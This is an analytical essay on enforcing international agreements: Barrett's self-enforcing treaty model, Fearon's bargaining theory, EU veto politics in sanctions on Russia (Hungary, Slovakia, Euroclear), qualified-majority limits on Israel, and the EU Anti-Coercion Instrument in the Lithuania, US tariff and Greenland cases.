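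Better monitoring and stronger penalties arrived together, so the case does not show how much each contributed. But it does show when punishment is easy to impose. A port that detains a ship loses little, faces little retaliation and does not need other ports to act at the same moment. Punishment was also easy in the case of the 1989 ivory ban. Japan gave up its plan to opt out after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other members hinted that they might not hold their next conference in Kyoto, since they would have lost almost nothing by meeting elsewhere.

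Downs and colleagues add a reason for weak enforcement that is unrelated to free riding. Political leaders know that in a recession they may want to protect their own industries, even if that breaks the rules. They therefore prefer penalties that are high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they need to. They will choose mild penalties even if another state offers to impose them.

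### Treaties that enforce themselves

Countries can also avoid punishment by staying out of a treaty or leaving it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked which treaties could survive if no outside authority enforced them and members were free to leave. Such a treaty is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Barrett works this out for ten identical countries that share a pollution problem.

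Each country gains 10 for every unit of pollution that any country removes. Removing pollution costs a country 0.125 times the square of the amount it removes, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone removes 40 units. Treaty members instead remove the amount that is best for the members as a group, so each member removes more whenever another country joins.

| Members | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit | Total for all ten |
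|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has three members, an outsider gets 6,200. If it joined as the fourth member, it would get 5,600, so it stays out. A treaty with all ten members would shrink, because each country would do better by leaving while the treaty had more than three members. The stable treaty has three members and achieves about 12% of the gains from full cooperation.

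When a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by removing less pollution themselves. This threat is credible because doing less is in their own interest once the group has one fewer country. But the threat is weak in a large group, where one departure hurts the others only slightly, so they have reason to reduce their own efforts only slightly.

The number three depends on the cost and benefit functions used, and with others the stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. Barrett's firmer result is that when many countries share a problem, a treaty of this kind adds little to what they would have done anyway. A large treaty is stable only when countries have little to gain from cooperating. Downs and colleagues similarly suspected that wide membership and good compliance often go with modest commitments.

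The Montreal Protocol seems to contradict the model, since nearly every country joined and the parties later tightened it, from halving the use of the main chemicals to phasing them out. Barrett attributes this to the members' threat to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. The threat was credible because the restrictions also benefited members, by stopping production from moving to countries without limits. When Russia said in the 1990s that it might not comply, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough. Downs and colleagues were less impressed. They noted that most of the cuts came before ratification, and quoted Barrett's own earlier doubt that the protocol had achieved much beyond what countries would have done separately. The trade threat may have mattered most for countries like Russia, which found the later, stricter limits expensive.

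The same logic explains why WTO members sometimes punish each other successfully. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The EU prepared duties on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs shortly before the EU duties were due in December 2003. In the 2008 article, Barrett treats this as a model of enforcement that Kyoto lacked. It is a favourable case, though, because the EU was the injured party, acted as a single bloc and could expect its duties to be decisive. Even so, the United States kept its tariffs for well over a year.

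### Bargaining over a deal that will last

Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to settle its terms, including who bears the burden of enforcement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models bargaining and enforcement together. In the bargaining stage, two states each hold out for the deal they prefer, and both lose the benefits of cooperation while they wait. In the enforcement stage, they must keep the deal although each could gain for a time by cheating. A deal is easier to enforce when states care about the future, detect cheating quickly and would lose a lot if cooperation ended. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

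States that care more about the future can keep a deal more easily, but they may find it harder to reach one. If the terms will bind a state for decades, better terms are worth a long wait. In Fearon's example, winning is worth 20% more than accepting the worse deal. In the slowest outcome his model allows, the average delay is one year if both states discount the future by 10% a year, two years at 5%, and ten years at 1%. These figures assume the states have only two deals to choose from. If they can also propose compromises, bargaining theory gives no clear answer, and in some models they agree at once.

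Fearon's main evidence comes from trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. This pattern fits his theory, since the Uruguay Round agreement had stronger enforcement. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Uruguay Round was also more complicated, and Fearon accepts that complexity causes delay too.

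Fearon's model also complicates the debate over compliance, because states that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over it. The negotiations researchers can study are therefore mostly those where enforcement looked manageable. Disputes over terms will then seem to be the main obstacle to agreement, even if fear of cheating kept many other negotiations from starting.

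This creates an awkward choice for states that want to share the cost of punishment. In the ten-state example, every state gains from any division in which its share of the cost is less than 2, and there are many such divisions to argue over. A permanent formula would assure each state in advance that it will not bear the cost alone, but states also have the most reason to fight over a permanent deal. A formula for a single crisis gives them less to fight over, but they have to negotiate it after the breach, while the target watches.

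## Who has to say yes: vetoes in European sanctions

For years, the EU's 27 governments approved their sanctions on Russia for only six months at a time. They had to reach the same agreement again at each renewal, and any one government could block it.

Sanctions start as a foreign-policy decision, which normally requires unanimity under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union. Each decision has an expiry date. For Russia, the economic sanctions, which restrict trade, finance, energy and technology, expired at the end of January and July unless renewed. The individual listings, which target named people and organisations, expired in mid-March and mid-September. Four times a year, any government could therefore threaten to end part of the sanctions by refusing to renew them. It could also block any new package.

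### What a renewal vote is worth

Vetoing a renewal ends sanctions that are already in force, whereas vetoing a new sanction leaves things as they were. When a renewal is due, the other governments therefore risk losing existing sanctions and face a deadline.

Suppose 26 governments would each lose 10 if the sanctions lapsed, and a 27th would gain 1. The 27th will vote for renewal in return for any concession worth more than 1 to it, and the others would together give up as much as 260 to get its vote. The size of the concession depends mostly on which side can better tolerate the approaching deadline. When the sanctions come up for renewal six months later, the same government can demand another concession.

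A government that trades its vote for concessions therefore has a reason to keep the renewal period short. In September 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, proposed renewing the listings every year instead of every six months, to give governments fewer chances to veto them. The proposal failed, The Kyiv Independent reported. A year later Slovakia was the only government still insisting on six-month renewals, according to the Robert Lansing Institute's *One Against 26* (2026).

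But the threat works only if the others believe the seller would let the sanctions lapse. A government that badly wants the sanctions cannot make that threat credibly. Unanimity gives all 27 governments the same formal power, but in practice it favours those that care least about the sanctions.

### Hungary and Slovakia, 2022 to 2025

Hungary won its first big concession in 2022, over the embargo on Russian oil. The other governments exempted crude that arrived by pipeline, which supplied most of landlocked Hungary's oil. They also dropped Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, from the list of people to sanction, though this did nothing to reduce the embargo's cost to Hungary.

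In January 2025, Hungary held up the renewal of the EU's economic sanctions on Russia because Ukraine had stopped carrying Russian gas to Europe. It settled for a European Commission statement on energy security. In March, it got three people removed from the sanctions list, including Mikhail Degtyarev, Russia's sports minister. The EU sanctioned him again in July 2026, after Hungary's government had changed.

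That summer Slovakia held up the 18th package for weeks because it objected to the EU's plan to phase out Russian gas by 2027. It could not veto the gas plan, which needed only a qualified majority, but it could veto the sanctions. Prime Minister Robert Fico gave way on the evening of 17 July, and ministers adopted the package the next day, as Agence Europe's *EU adopts its 18th package of sanctions against Russia* reports. In return Slovakia received what it called "guarantees" on gas prices, according to Telegraph.ng's *EU approves 18th sanctions package on Russia over Ukraine war*.

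Slovakia and Hungary asked for further concessions at the September 2025 renewal. Slovakia wanted the EU to delist Mikhail Fridman and Alisher Usmanov, and Hungary named four other businessmen. The Kyiv Independent reported that the EU renewed the listings three days before they expired and kept all six men on them.

Most of these concessions were small compared with the sanctions they preserved. The greater harm may have been the time that 25 other governments spent on them, and the worry that a government seeking concessions would one day refuse to drop its veto. By late 2025 that worry mattered a great deal, because the EU wanted to lend Ukraine money against assets that a single veto could release.

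### Taking the central bank's money out of the veto's reach

In 2022 the EU froze the Russian central bank's reserves in Europe, worth about €210 billion. Member states had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, as they did the other economic sanctions. If one renewal had failed, Russia could have asked for its money back.

On 12 December 2025 the Council changed the legal basis of the freeze. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament has no vote. Governments had used the article mostly for emergencies such as energy shortages (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). Five of the six regulations they based on it in 2022 and 2023 dealt with energy. This time 25 governments voted for the freeze and two, Hungary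 and Slovakia, voted against it (LaPresse 2025). Together those two countries have about 3% of the EU's population.

Because the article covers economic measures, the Council had to give economic reasons. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans transferring any of the assets to Russia's central bank on the ground that a transfer would harm the EU's economy. The Council reasoned that Russia would spend the money on sabotage and other hostile acts in Europe, and on prolonging a war that already costs EU governments a great deal. The ban lasts until Russia ends the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU economy.

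Before the change of legal basis, one government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. Now the Council can end it only by amending the regulation, which requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority, so the freeze stays in place if the Council is divided. The Commission must review the regulation by 31 December 2026 and every year after that, but the review does not require a new vote on the freeze.

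Whether the freeze will survive in court is less certain. Russia's central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation (case T-150/26; Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). *From Security to Economics* (2025), on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and that the Council exceeded its powers by using an economic article of the EU treaties. If the court agrees, the freeze will presumably depend on unanimous renewals again.

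Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted for the freeze but recorded that its method should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Belgium said it was voting in favour out of "a cooperative attitude", according to Belga's *Belgium votes for European emergency law, but continues to oppose Euroclear loan*. Even if all four had joined Hungary and Slovakia in voting against, the six would have represented only about 21% of the EU's population, too little to block the measure.

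### The loan that Belgium would not accept

The freeze was partly preparation for a loan to Ukraine. About €185 billion of the Russian assets were held at Euroclear, a Brussels company that keeps securities for banks and central banks. Many of the bonds had matured into cash, which Euroclear owed to Russia's central bank but could not pay out. The Commission proposed that the EU borrow this cash without interest and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay only if Russia paid reparations.

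Under this plan Euroclear would still have owed Russia the money. If the sanctions had lapsed, or a court had ordered repayment, it would have needed cash it no longer had, and Belgium would have had to step in. The blocked money at Euroclear was almost a third of Belgium's annual output, according to Newsday's figures. Euroclear also had about €17 billion of its own and its clients' money in Russia, where Russian courts could reach it, and Russia's central bank sued it in Moscow on the day the EU voted on the freeze, as Fortune (2025) reported.

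According to the Centre for European Reform's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan*, Belgian Prime Minister Bart De Wever feared, among other things, that the sanctions behind the loan would collapse and force Euroclear to repay early. Hungary's power to end the freeze had therefore made the loan riskier for Belgium. The new regulation removed much of that risk but did not address lawsuits or retaliation.

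De Wever wanted the other governments to share every remaining loss. *How the EU's reparations loan for Ukraine fell apart* (Liboreiro, 2025) describes the attempt month by month. The Commission offered binding guarantees, but the European Central Bank refused to act as a lender of last resort, and Euroclear called the legal texts "very fragile". At the summit on 18 December, negotiators floated a compromise with "uncapped" guarantees. The leaders dropped the loan when they saw that they might have to bail out the Belgian banking system. Nearly all of them had wanted Russia to pay, but too few would accept an open-ended share of the risk.

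In principle, a qualified majority could have adopted the scheme over Belgium's objections, as Responsible Statecraft noted. Some leaders considered it. Latvia's prime minister, Evika Siliņa, asked "why not?" if no other option remained, according to Euromaidan Press' *Is the EU ready to force through the €210 billion Ukraine loan*. Belgium and its known allies (Italy, Bulgaria, Malta and Czechia), together with Hungary and Slovakia, had only 23% of the EU's population, too little to block the scheme. France also had legal doubts, and adding it raises the share to about 38%, enough to block it. De Wever said afterwards that many countries that had kept quiet were also very critical of the finances, so the supporters may never have had a qualified majority.

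Outvoting Belgium would have been awkward even with enough votes. The scheme relied on a Belgian company under Belgian supervision, and Belgium bore most of the risk. Article 122 requires the Council to act "in a spirit of solidarity between Member States", and Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* questions whether overruling Belgium would have met that requirement.

Instead the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets, backed by the EU budget. This option needed unanimity, and Hungary had promised to veto it. *A bitter compromise over the EU's financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025), by OSW, a Warsaw research centre on eastern Europe, explains that the leaders avoided a veto by leaving Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia out of the guarantees. The other 24 went ahead under the treaty's rules for cooperation among a smaller group. The option the leaders gave up did not formally need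 everyone's consent, but they could not leave out Belgium, because Euroclear is there.

### Vetoes without Viktor Orbán

At the March 2026 renewal, Slovakia again demanded that the EU take Usmanov and Fridman off its sanctions list. Belga's *EU extends Russia sanctions after last-minute deal* reports that Hungary dropped its own demands and did not join a veto, and that Slovakia gave way once it was alone. The EU removed seven people from the list, but five of them were dead and the EU's lawyers considered the cases against the other two weak. Some 2,600 listings stayed in force.

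The 20th package took longer. The Commission presented it in early February 2026, but Hungary and Slovakia blocked it over a dispute with Ukraine about the damaged Druzhba oil pipeline, lifting their vetoes in April once the pipeline was working again. *EU agrees fresh sanctions on Russia* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that Greece and Malta meanwhile resisted the package's main element, a ban on insurance, port access and other services for tankers carrying Russian crude. Greece has a large shipping industry and Malta a large ship registry, and both feared losing business to China and India. The EU governments approved the ban but suspended it until the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to the same. The United States was relaxing its own oil sanctions on Russia at the time, so the suspension had no obvious end.

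The 20th package was also the first to use the anti-circumvention tool, which the EU created in June 2023. The tool lets the Council ban sales of particular goods to any country that keeps serving as a route to Russia, and using it also requires unanimity. The first target was Kyrgyzstan, which may no longer buy computer-controlled machine tools or radios from the EU. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan had risen from €263 million in 2021 to €2.5 billion in 2024. The decision came almost three years after the EU created the tool and covered two kinds of goods in one fairly small country, though the law firm Ropes & Gray sees wider significance in it. The package that followed in July did not add a second country.

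By then Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister and the main opponent of the sanctions, had lost power. In June the governments renewed the economic sanctions for a full year, to 31 July 2027, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. But new sanctions were not much easier to agree on. OSW's *The EU's twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* (2026) argues that other governments now had to defend their own interests openly because they could no longer rely on a Hungarian veto.

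Several EU states objected to parts of the proposed sanctions on Russia during nearly two months of talks. Greece blocked a ban on European ships carrying Russian liquefied natural gas (LNG). Bulgaria was the main opponent of sanctions on Patriarch Kirill, whom Hungary had protected in 2022. Germany and Portugal objected to limits on Russian fish, which they import in large quantities, and Mediterranean countries with income from Russian tourists resisted an entry ban on Russian soldiers. Measures affecting Austria's Raiffeisen Bank were another obstacle, according to Palasciano, Stasiuk and Valero (2026), in *EU delays Russia sanctions as oil price cap remains unresolved*.

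Greece's objection shows how much one exemption can weaken sanctions. It protected Dynagas, a shipping company whose seven ice-class carriers serve Russia's Yamal LNG plant in the Arctic. OSW estimates that without those ships the plant would have had to cut production. A diplomat told Reuters (2026) that governments had shown "solidarity with Greece" and expected Greece to do the same for others. If they keep that bargain, each country's exemption makes the next one easier to get. High gas prices also strengthened Greece's position, since a cut in Russian exports would have hurt European buyers.

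The September 2026 renewal of the listings was harder than the one in March. On 14 September, a day before the deadline, ambassadors extended them for only one week. Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026) blamed a joint veto by France and Slovakia. Kenyon (2026) disagreed in *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover*, arguing that France supported renewal and had offered Usmanov's removal as a compromise. But The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) reported that France and Luxembourg had requested the delistings agreed a week later, which suggests France was more than a go-between. Meduza's *A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy* (2026) noted that France received a pardon for one of its citizens in Azerbaijan in exchange, while Luxembourg was facing a lawsuit from Fridman for a huge sum.

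Slovakia had asked for the same two names in March and got nothing. The outcome changed partly because France is harder to isolate, and partly because the other governments now got a 36-month renewal in return. If the economic sanctions stay on a yearly cycle, governments will face four renewal votes by the end of September 2029, instead of the twelve under the old calendar.

Latvia, which opposed the delistings, had a veto too. But using it would have ended the sanctions on some 3,000 people and organisations, and Latvia cared far more about keeping those sanctions than about keeping two men on the list. It planned to abstain, and Belgium did abstain, which let the deal through.

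### Israel and the missing qualified majority

Disputes like these are a reason to lower the voting threshold, but the EU's dispute over Israel shows the limits of doing so. A 1995 agreement gives Israeli goods preferential access to the EU market and makes respect for human rights an essential element of the relationship. In June 2025 an EU review found indications that Israel was in breach because of its conduct in Gaza and the West Bank. In September the Commission proposed suspending the trade preferences, which needed only a qualified majority because it is a matter of trade policy.

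The proposal would have put ordinary tariffs on about 37% of Israel's exports to the EU, at a cost of roughly €227 million a year. That is small compared with total exports of about €16 billion, but the proposal still lacked the votes because Germany and Italy would not support it. After the October ceasefire in Gaza, ministers did not pursue it further.

Every January, the Council updates the population figures that determine which governments can form a blocking minority. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the EU, 2025) sets the figures for votes in 2026. The EU has about 450.4 million people, so the 35% threshold for blocking is 157.6 million. Germany and Italy together fall about 15 million short, but adding Czechia and Hungary more than makes up the difference.

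| Member state | Population (millions) | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.6 | 18.6% |
| Italy | 58.9 | 13.1% |
| Czechia | 10.9 | 2.4% |
| Hungary | 9.5 | 2.1% |
| Total | 162.9 | 36.2% |

These four can therefore stop any measure that needs a qualified majority, including countermeasures under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, by voting against it or just abstaining. Other groups can do so without Germany or Italy, such as France, Spain, Poland and Belgium, which together have almost 37% of the EU's population.

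In May 2025, 17 of the 27 EU governments supported holding the review of Israel's conduct, nine opposed it and Latvia was neutral. A qualified majority needs 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. The 17 had only about 58%, so even if all of them had gone on to support suspension, which is a generous assumption, they would have been about seven points short. Either Germany or Italy could have closed that gap. Without Germany or Italy, the supporters would have had to win over several of the eight smaller governments that had not backed even the review.

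### The case for keeping the veto

Defenders of unanimity argue that each government should have to consent to sanctions, because they can cost one country far more than the rest and voters there can remove only their own government. If the other 26 governments had committed Belgium to the Euroclear loan, Belgians could not have voted those governments out. The member states also gave the EU its foreign-policy powers on condition that each kept a veto. If a majority can avoid that condition by describing a foreign-policy measure as economic, small states may trust the EU less with new powers. Kreilinger warns that governments that opposed the Article 122 freeze may respond by vetoing other decisions that still need unanimity.

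Another argument for unanimity is practical, since national customs offices, bank supervisors and prosecutors carry out EU sanctions, and a government that lost the vote could neglect the work. A unanimous decision also shows the target that it will not easily find a partner among the states imposing the sanctions. This may partly explain the EU's relatively good record with the sanctions it does impose, although Weber's evidence fits equally well with the EU agreeing to sanction only easy targets.

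The consent argument is strong for Belgium, reasonable for Greece, and weak for a government that demands an oligarch's removal from the sanctions list, since the listing costs that country little or nothing. Unanimity has not ensured careful enforcement. Exports to Kyrgyzstan grew almost tenfold in the first years of sanctions that every government had approved. Governments also collect EU anti-dumping duties that they opposed.

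The treaty already offers a middle way. EU leaders can move some foreign-policy decisions to a qualified majority, and a government could still object for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". It would have to give its reasons in public, and an objection over Usmanov would be harder to justify than one over Euroclear. But the leaders must agree to the switch unanimously, and a government that benefits from its veto has no reason to agree. *Could Ukraine's Reparations Loan End The EU's Paralysing Foreign Policy Veto?* (Social Europe, October 2025) suggested that adopting the Ukraine loan by qualified majority might end the veto. Two months later the leaders gave up on the loan.

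How much a lower threshold would help depends on how many governments are reluctant and how large they are.

| Measure | Reluctant governments | Share of EU population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze under Article 122 | Hungary, Slovakia | 3% | Adopted by qualified majority |
| Ban on services for Russian oil tankers | Greece, Malta | 2% | Suspended under unanimity |
| Loan based on frozen assets | Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria, Malta, Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia; France had doubts | 23%, or 38% with France | Dropped, though a qualified majority could have adopted it |
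| Suspension of Israel's trade preferences | Germany, Italy and up to eight others | Up to 42% | No qualified majority |

The tanker ban is the clearest case for changing the rule, since two small countries held up a measure most others wanted. The loan could have been put to a vote under a lower threshold, but its supporters did not force one because the main cost would have fallen on a country whose help they needed. On Israel, the reluctant countries were together too large for the lower threshold to help. A qualified majority gets a measure past a few isolated objectors, but it does little when two of the largest states are reluctant and a few smaller ones agree with them.

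## Uneven costs and fear of retaliation: the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument is a trade law, so the EU can use it by qualified majority, and one or two governments cannot block it. That should make it easier to use than sanctions, yet in almost three years the EU has never used it. A likely explanation is that the costs fall unevenly. A foreign state usually puts pressure on a few member states, but a response needs the votes of 15, most of which have lost nothing so far and would risk retaliation by joining in.

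### What the law requires

The EU regulation defines economic coercion by its purpose. A foreign state commits it when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The act can even be an official statement of opinion. A Chinese ban on European beef would be coercion if Beijing wanted a member state to stop receiving Taiwanese ministers, but ordinary protectionism if it only wanted to help Chinese farmers.

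The Commission and the Council must consider five factors before they call a measure coercion: how severe and lasting it is, whether the foreign state has a pattern of such interference, how far the measure intrudes on an area of sovereignty, whether the state has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter by negotiation or in court. A government that wants to avoid a confrontation can cite the last two as respectable grounds for voting no.

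The Commission may examine a suspicious measure on its own initiative or on request, but it does not have to. If it concludes that coercion exists, it proposes a finding to the Council. Once the Council adopts the finding, the Commission asks the foreign government to stop and tries to settle the dispute through talks, mediation or an international court. It can draft countermeasures only if this fails and it judges them necessary and in the EU's interest.

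| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | The Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Finding | The Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, and normally no more than 10 |
| Engagement with the foreign state | The Commission | Up to 6 months, longer if justified |
| Countermeasures | The Commission, after a committee vote | None |
| Start of the countermeasures | The Commission sets the date | Up to 3 months after adoption, longer if circumstances require |

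If each step used its full normal time limit, the procedure would last about 15 months, plus the time needed to draft the countermeasures and vote on them. But the law sets no minimum for any step. The German Marshall Fund notes that the Commission can speed up the examination. In justified cases it can also skip the final warning to the foreign government. If the coercion is still only a threat, the EU can adopt countermeasures in advance that take effect on the day the foreign state carries out the threat.

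If the committee that votes on the countermeasures reaches no opinion, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee. If that committee also reaches no opinion, the EU's general rules on committees allow the Commission to adopt the measure anyway. The finding of coercion has no such fallback, because the Council must adopt it by qualified majority. Abstaining is therefore more effective at blocking the finding than at blocking the countermeasures.

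The law lists ten kinds of countermeasure. Five restrict trade in goods: higher customs duties, limits on imports or exports, restrictions on goods in transit or on sale inside the EU, bans or limits on products covered by EU chemicals rules, and bans or limits on products covered by EU rules on food, plant and animal health. The other five cover public contracts, services, foreign direct investment, intellectual property rights, and banking, insurance and capital markets. If the foreign measure is unlawful under international law, the EU may respond in ways that would otherwise breach its own commitments. It can target a particular sector or region, or companies that the foreign government controls.

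Fondation Robert Schuman's *Faire payer la coercition économique* recalls that commentators were already calling the proposed law a "trade bazooka" in 2022. The nickname fits the list of measures better than the rules on their size. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU, although the gravity of the coercion also counts. The Commission must prefer effective measures that do little harm to European firms and consumers, and must suspend them if the foreign state suspends its coercion. If a foreign government thinks the chance of an EU response is one in two, it can expect to suffer on average no more than half the damage it does. It may accept that damage in return for a political concession.

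### Twenty-seven episodes, and never enough victims

Schaupp's November 2026 paper for GTPO tests this procedure against the coercion that member states have faced. The observatory compiled the publicly documented episodes of economic coercion against member states since 2016 and found 27. The states that were direct targets or particularly exposed could not have made up the qualified majority for a finding in any of them. The broadest episode involved seven states, and 12 of the EU's 27 members do not appear in the dataset.

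The main obstacle to a finding of coercion is the number of states that must vote for it. The seven largest members have about 74% of the EU's population, more than the 65% required, but they would still need eight other governments to vote with them. A small state coerced alone would need at least 14 other governments. By the joining rule, a government unaffected by the coercion gains little from a finding beyond some protection against future cases, but it risks retaliation soon.

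If 12 states never appear, the other 15 have each been involved at least once. A finding needs 15 states, so past victims could reach one on their own only if all of them supported the new victim and together they had 65% of the population.

The dataset leaves out threats that never became public, including those that a government quietly gave in to, which may be the most successful of all. The comparison with 15 also does not show how unaffected governments would vote, and they do sometimes support a response. In April 2025, 26 of the 27 governments voted for countermeasures against American steel and aluminium tariffs, although many of them export little of either metal. The paper therefore shows that victims cannot secure a finding by themselves, but not that a finding is out of reach.

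### Lithuania

In November 2021 Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name. Its offices elsewhere in Europe mostly use "Taipei", which offends Beijing less. China downgraded its diplomatic relations with Lithuania. In early December Lithuania disappeared from the Chinese customs system, and importers could no longer clear Lithuanian goods.

China bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so losing that market did little damage by itself. But China also blocked trade between Lithuania and other EU countries, according to *Tough trade*, a study by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Companies elsewhere in Europe found that China might refuse products containing Lithuanian parts. Pressure also came from within the EU, as the German-Baltic Chamber of Commerce warned the Lithuanian government that German investors might close their factories in the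 country unless relations with China improved.

The EU took the dispute to the WTO in January 2022, suspended the case two years later and then let it lapse without a ruling.

The idea for the Anti-Coercion Instrument predates the customs block on Lithuania, which is often treated as the reason for it. The Commission published its proposal on 8 December 2021, only days after the block, but had been working on the text for most of that year (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022). Trier University traces the idea partly to Donald Trump's first term as US president, when Congress imposed sanctions on firms building the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline between Russia and Germany, and Trump threatened France with tariffs. Lithuania's case made the proposal more urgent and gave it a sympathetic victim.

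The law might not have helped even if it had existed in 2021. At least 14 other governments would have had to formally accuse China of coercion. Germany alone sold China about €100 billion of goods that year, many times Lithuania's entire trade with China, so German firms had much more to lose from a wider conflict than from letting Lithuania cope on its own.

### The tariffs that the EU adopted and then suspended

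In March 2025 the United States imposed 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium. The EU prepared retaliatory duties under an older trade law and put American whiskey on its first list. Trump then threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits. France, Italy and Ireland, which had the most to lose, lobbied the Commission, and it took whiskey off the list.

On 9 April, 26 EU governments voted for duties on about €21 billion of American goods, with only Hungary against. Hours later Trump paused most of the other tariffs he had just announced, and the EU suspended its own before they took effect. In July the governments approved a longer list, worth €93 billion, which was due to start on 7 August. On 27 July von der Leyen accepted a deal that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the EU suspended the longer list for six months.

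France had wanted to start the anti-coercion procedure, but von der Leyen said in July that the situation was not yet extraordinary enough. Šefčovič defended the deal by arguing that the EU had to consider security and Ukraine as well as trade. Almost every government had approved the duties, so a lack of votes cannot explain the outcome. The EU was unwilling to let the duties take effect, which puts the case under "not worth it" rather than "blocked".

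The suspended retaliation list seems to have made little difference to the headline tariff rate. Trump had threatened the EU with 30% and settled for 15%, but Japan had reached a deal at the same rate a few days earlier without preparing any retaliation. The list may still have mattered for some of the exemptions.

### Greenland

Trump wanted the United States to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. On 17 January 2026 he announced a 10% tariff on goods from eight European countries that had sent soldiers there, starting on 1 February and rising to 25% in June. Six of the eight were EU members: Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France and the Netherlands.

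This fits the law's definition closely, since the tariff was meant to force a decision about territory. Germany's vice-chancellor, Lars Klingbeil, said the EU should be prepared to use the instrument, and French president Emmanuel Macron supported using it, according to *German vice-chancellor weighs deploying EU anti-coercion measures against Trump*. But the six targeted members had only about 43% of the EU's population, and nine more governments would have had to vote for a finding of coercion. The Commission had not opened an examination when Trump dropped the threat four days later, after meeting NATO's secretary general.

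Talk of using the instrument may have helped persuade Trump to back down, but several other things could also explain his decision. American share prices had fallen by about 2% the day before, some Republicans in Congress opposed the plan, and the European Parliament had stopped work on the laws that would carry out the 2025 tariff deal.

The EU also had a more immediate threat. The suspension of its €93 billion list was due to expire in early February, and the duties would then start without a new vote. Unlike the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the list therefore had a credible procedure with a date attached. If a European threat changed Trump's mind, it was probably this one. After he withdrew the tariffs, the Commission said it would extend the suspension for another six months.

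### Renewed American pressure in mid-2026

In June 2026 the United States opened a Section 301 investigation into what Germany pays for medicines. Section 301 of the US Trade Act lets the government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond, often with tariffs. Zurstrassen and Schaupp cite the case as an example of how unpredictable this law can be. Under the EU's definition, a threat of tariffs meant to change a member state's health policy could well be coercion. But the US government could answer that American patients pay more because Europeans pay too little, and that a formal investigation is an orderly way to raise the matter. Both arguments correspond to factors the Council must consider.

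At about this time, European Business Magazine's *Germany Backs France on US-Style Tariffs* reported that Berlin had moved close enough to the French position to endorse the instrument, and concluded that American tariffs had done more damage than German exporters would tolerate. The shift mattered because a finding is hard to pass without Germany's vote. But Germany risked little by endorsing the instrument before anyone had proposed a finding, and it remained more cautious about China.

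The 2025 deal with the United States contains a smaller threat that is easier to use. If the United States still charges more than 15% on goods made from European steel and aluminium on 31 December 2026, the Commission may suspend the tariff cuts that the EU granted on American steel and aluminium. Because the condition is a specific tariff rate on a fixed date, nobody has to decide whether the United States has used coercion.

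### How a target uses retaliation

In the joining rule, a sender's own trade losses, c, depend mostly on what it buys and sells, but the target can decide which states suffer the retaliation, r.

Suppose a finding would be worth 2 units to each of the 27 governments, and the target can retaliate with 27 units of damage in total. If it spreads the damage evenly, each government loses 1 and still gains from voting yes. If it aims all the damage at four large states with just over 35% of the EU's population, enough to block the finding, each of them loses almost 7. Those four vote no and the finding fails, even though the 27 governments together would have gained 54 and lost only 27. If the four believe the threat, the target does not have to carry it out.

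Both sides in these disputes have chosen their targets in this way. In 2018 the EU answered an earlier round of American steel tariffs with duties on Kentucky bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. Bourbon came from the home state of the Republican leader in the US Senate, and Harley-Davidson had its headquarters in the home state of the Speaker of the House. Cecilia Malmström, who was the EU's trade commissioner in 2018, explained the choice at a November 2026 panel in Milan, according to IEP Bocconi, an institute for European policymaking.

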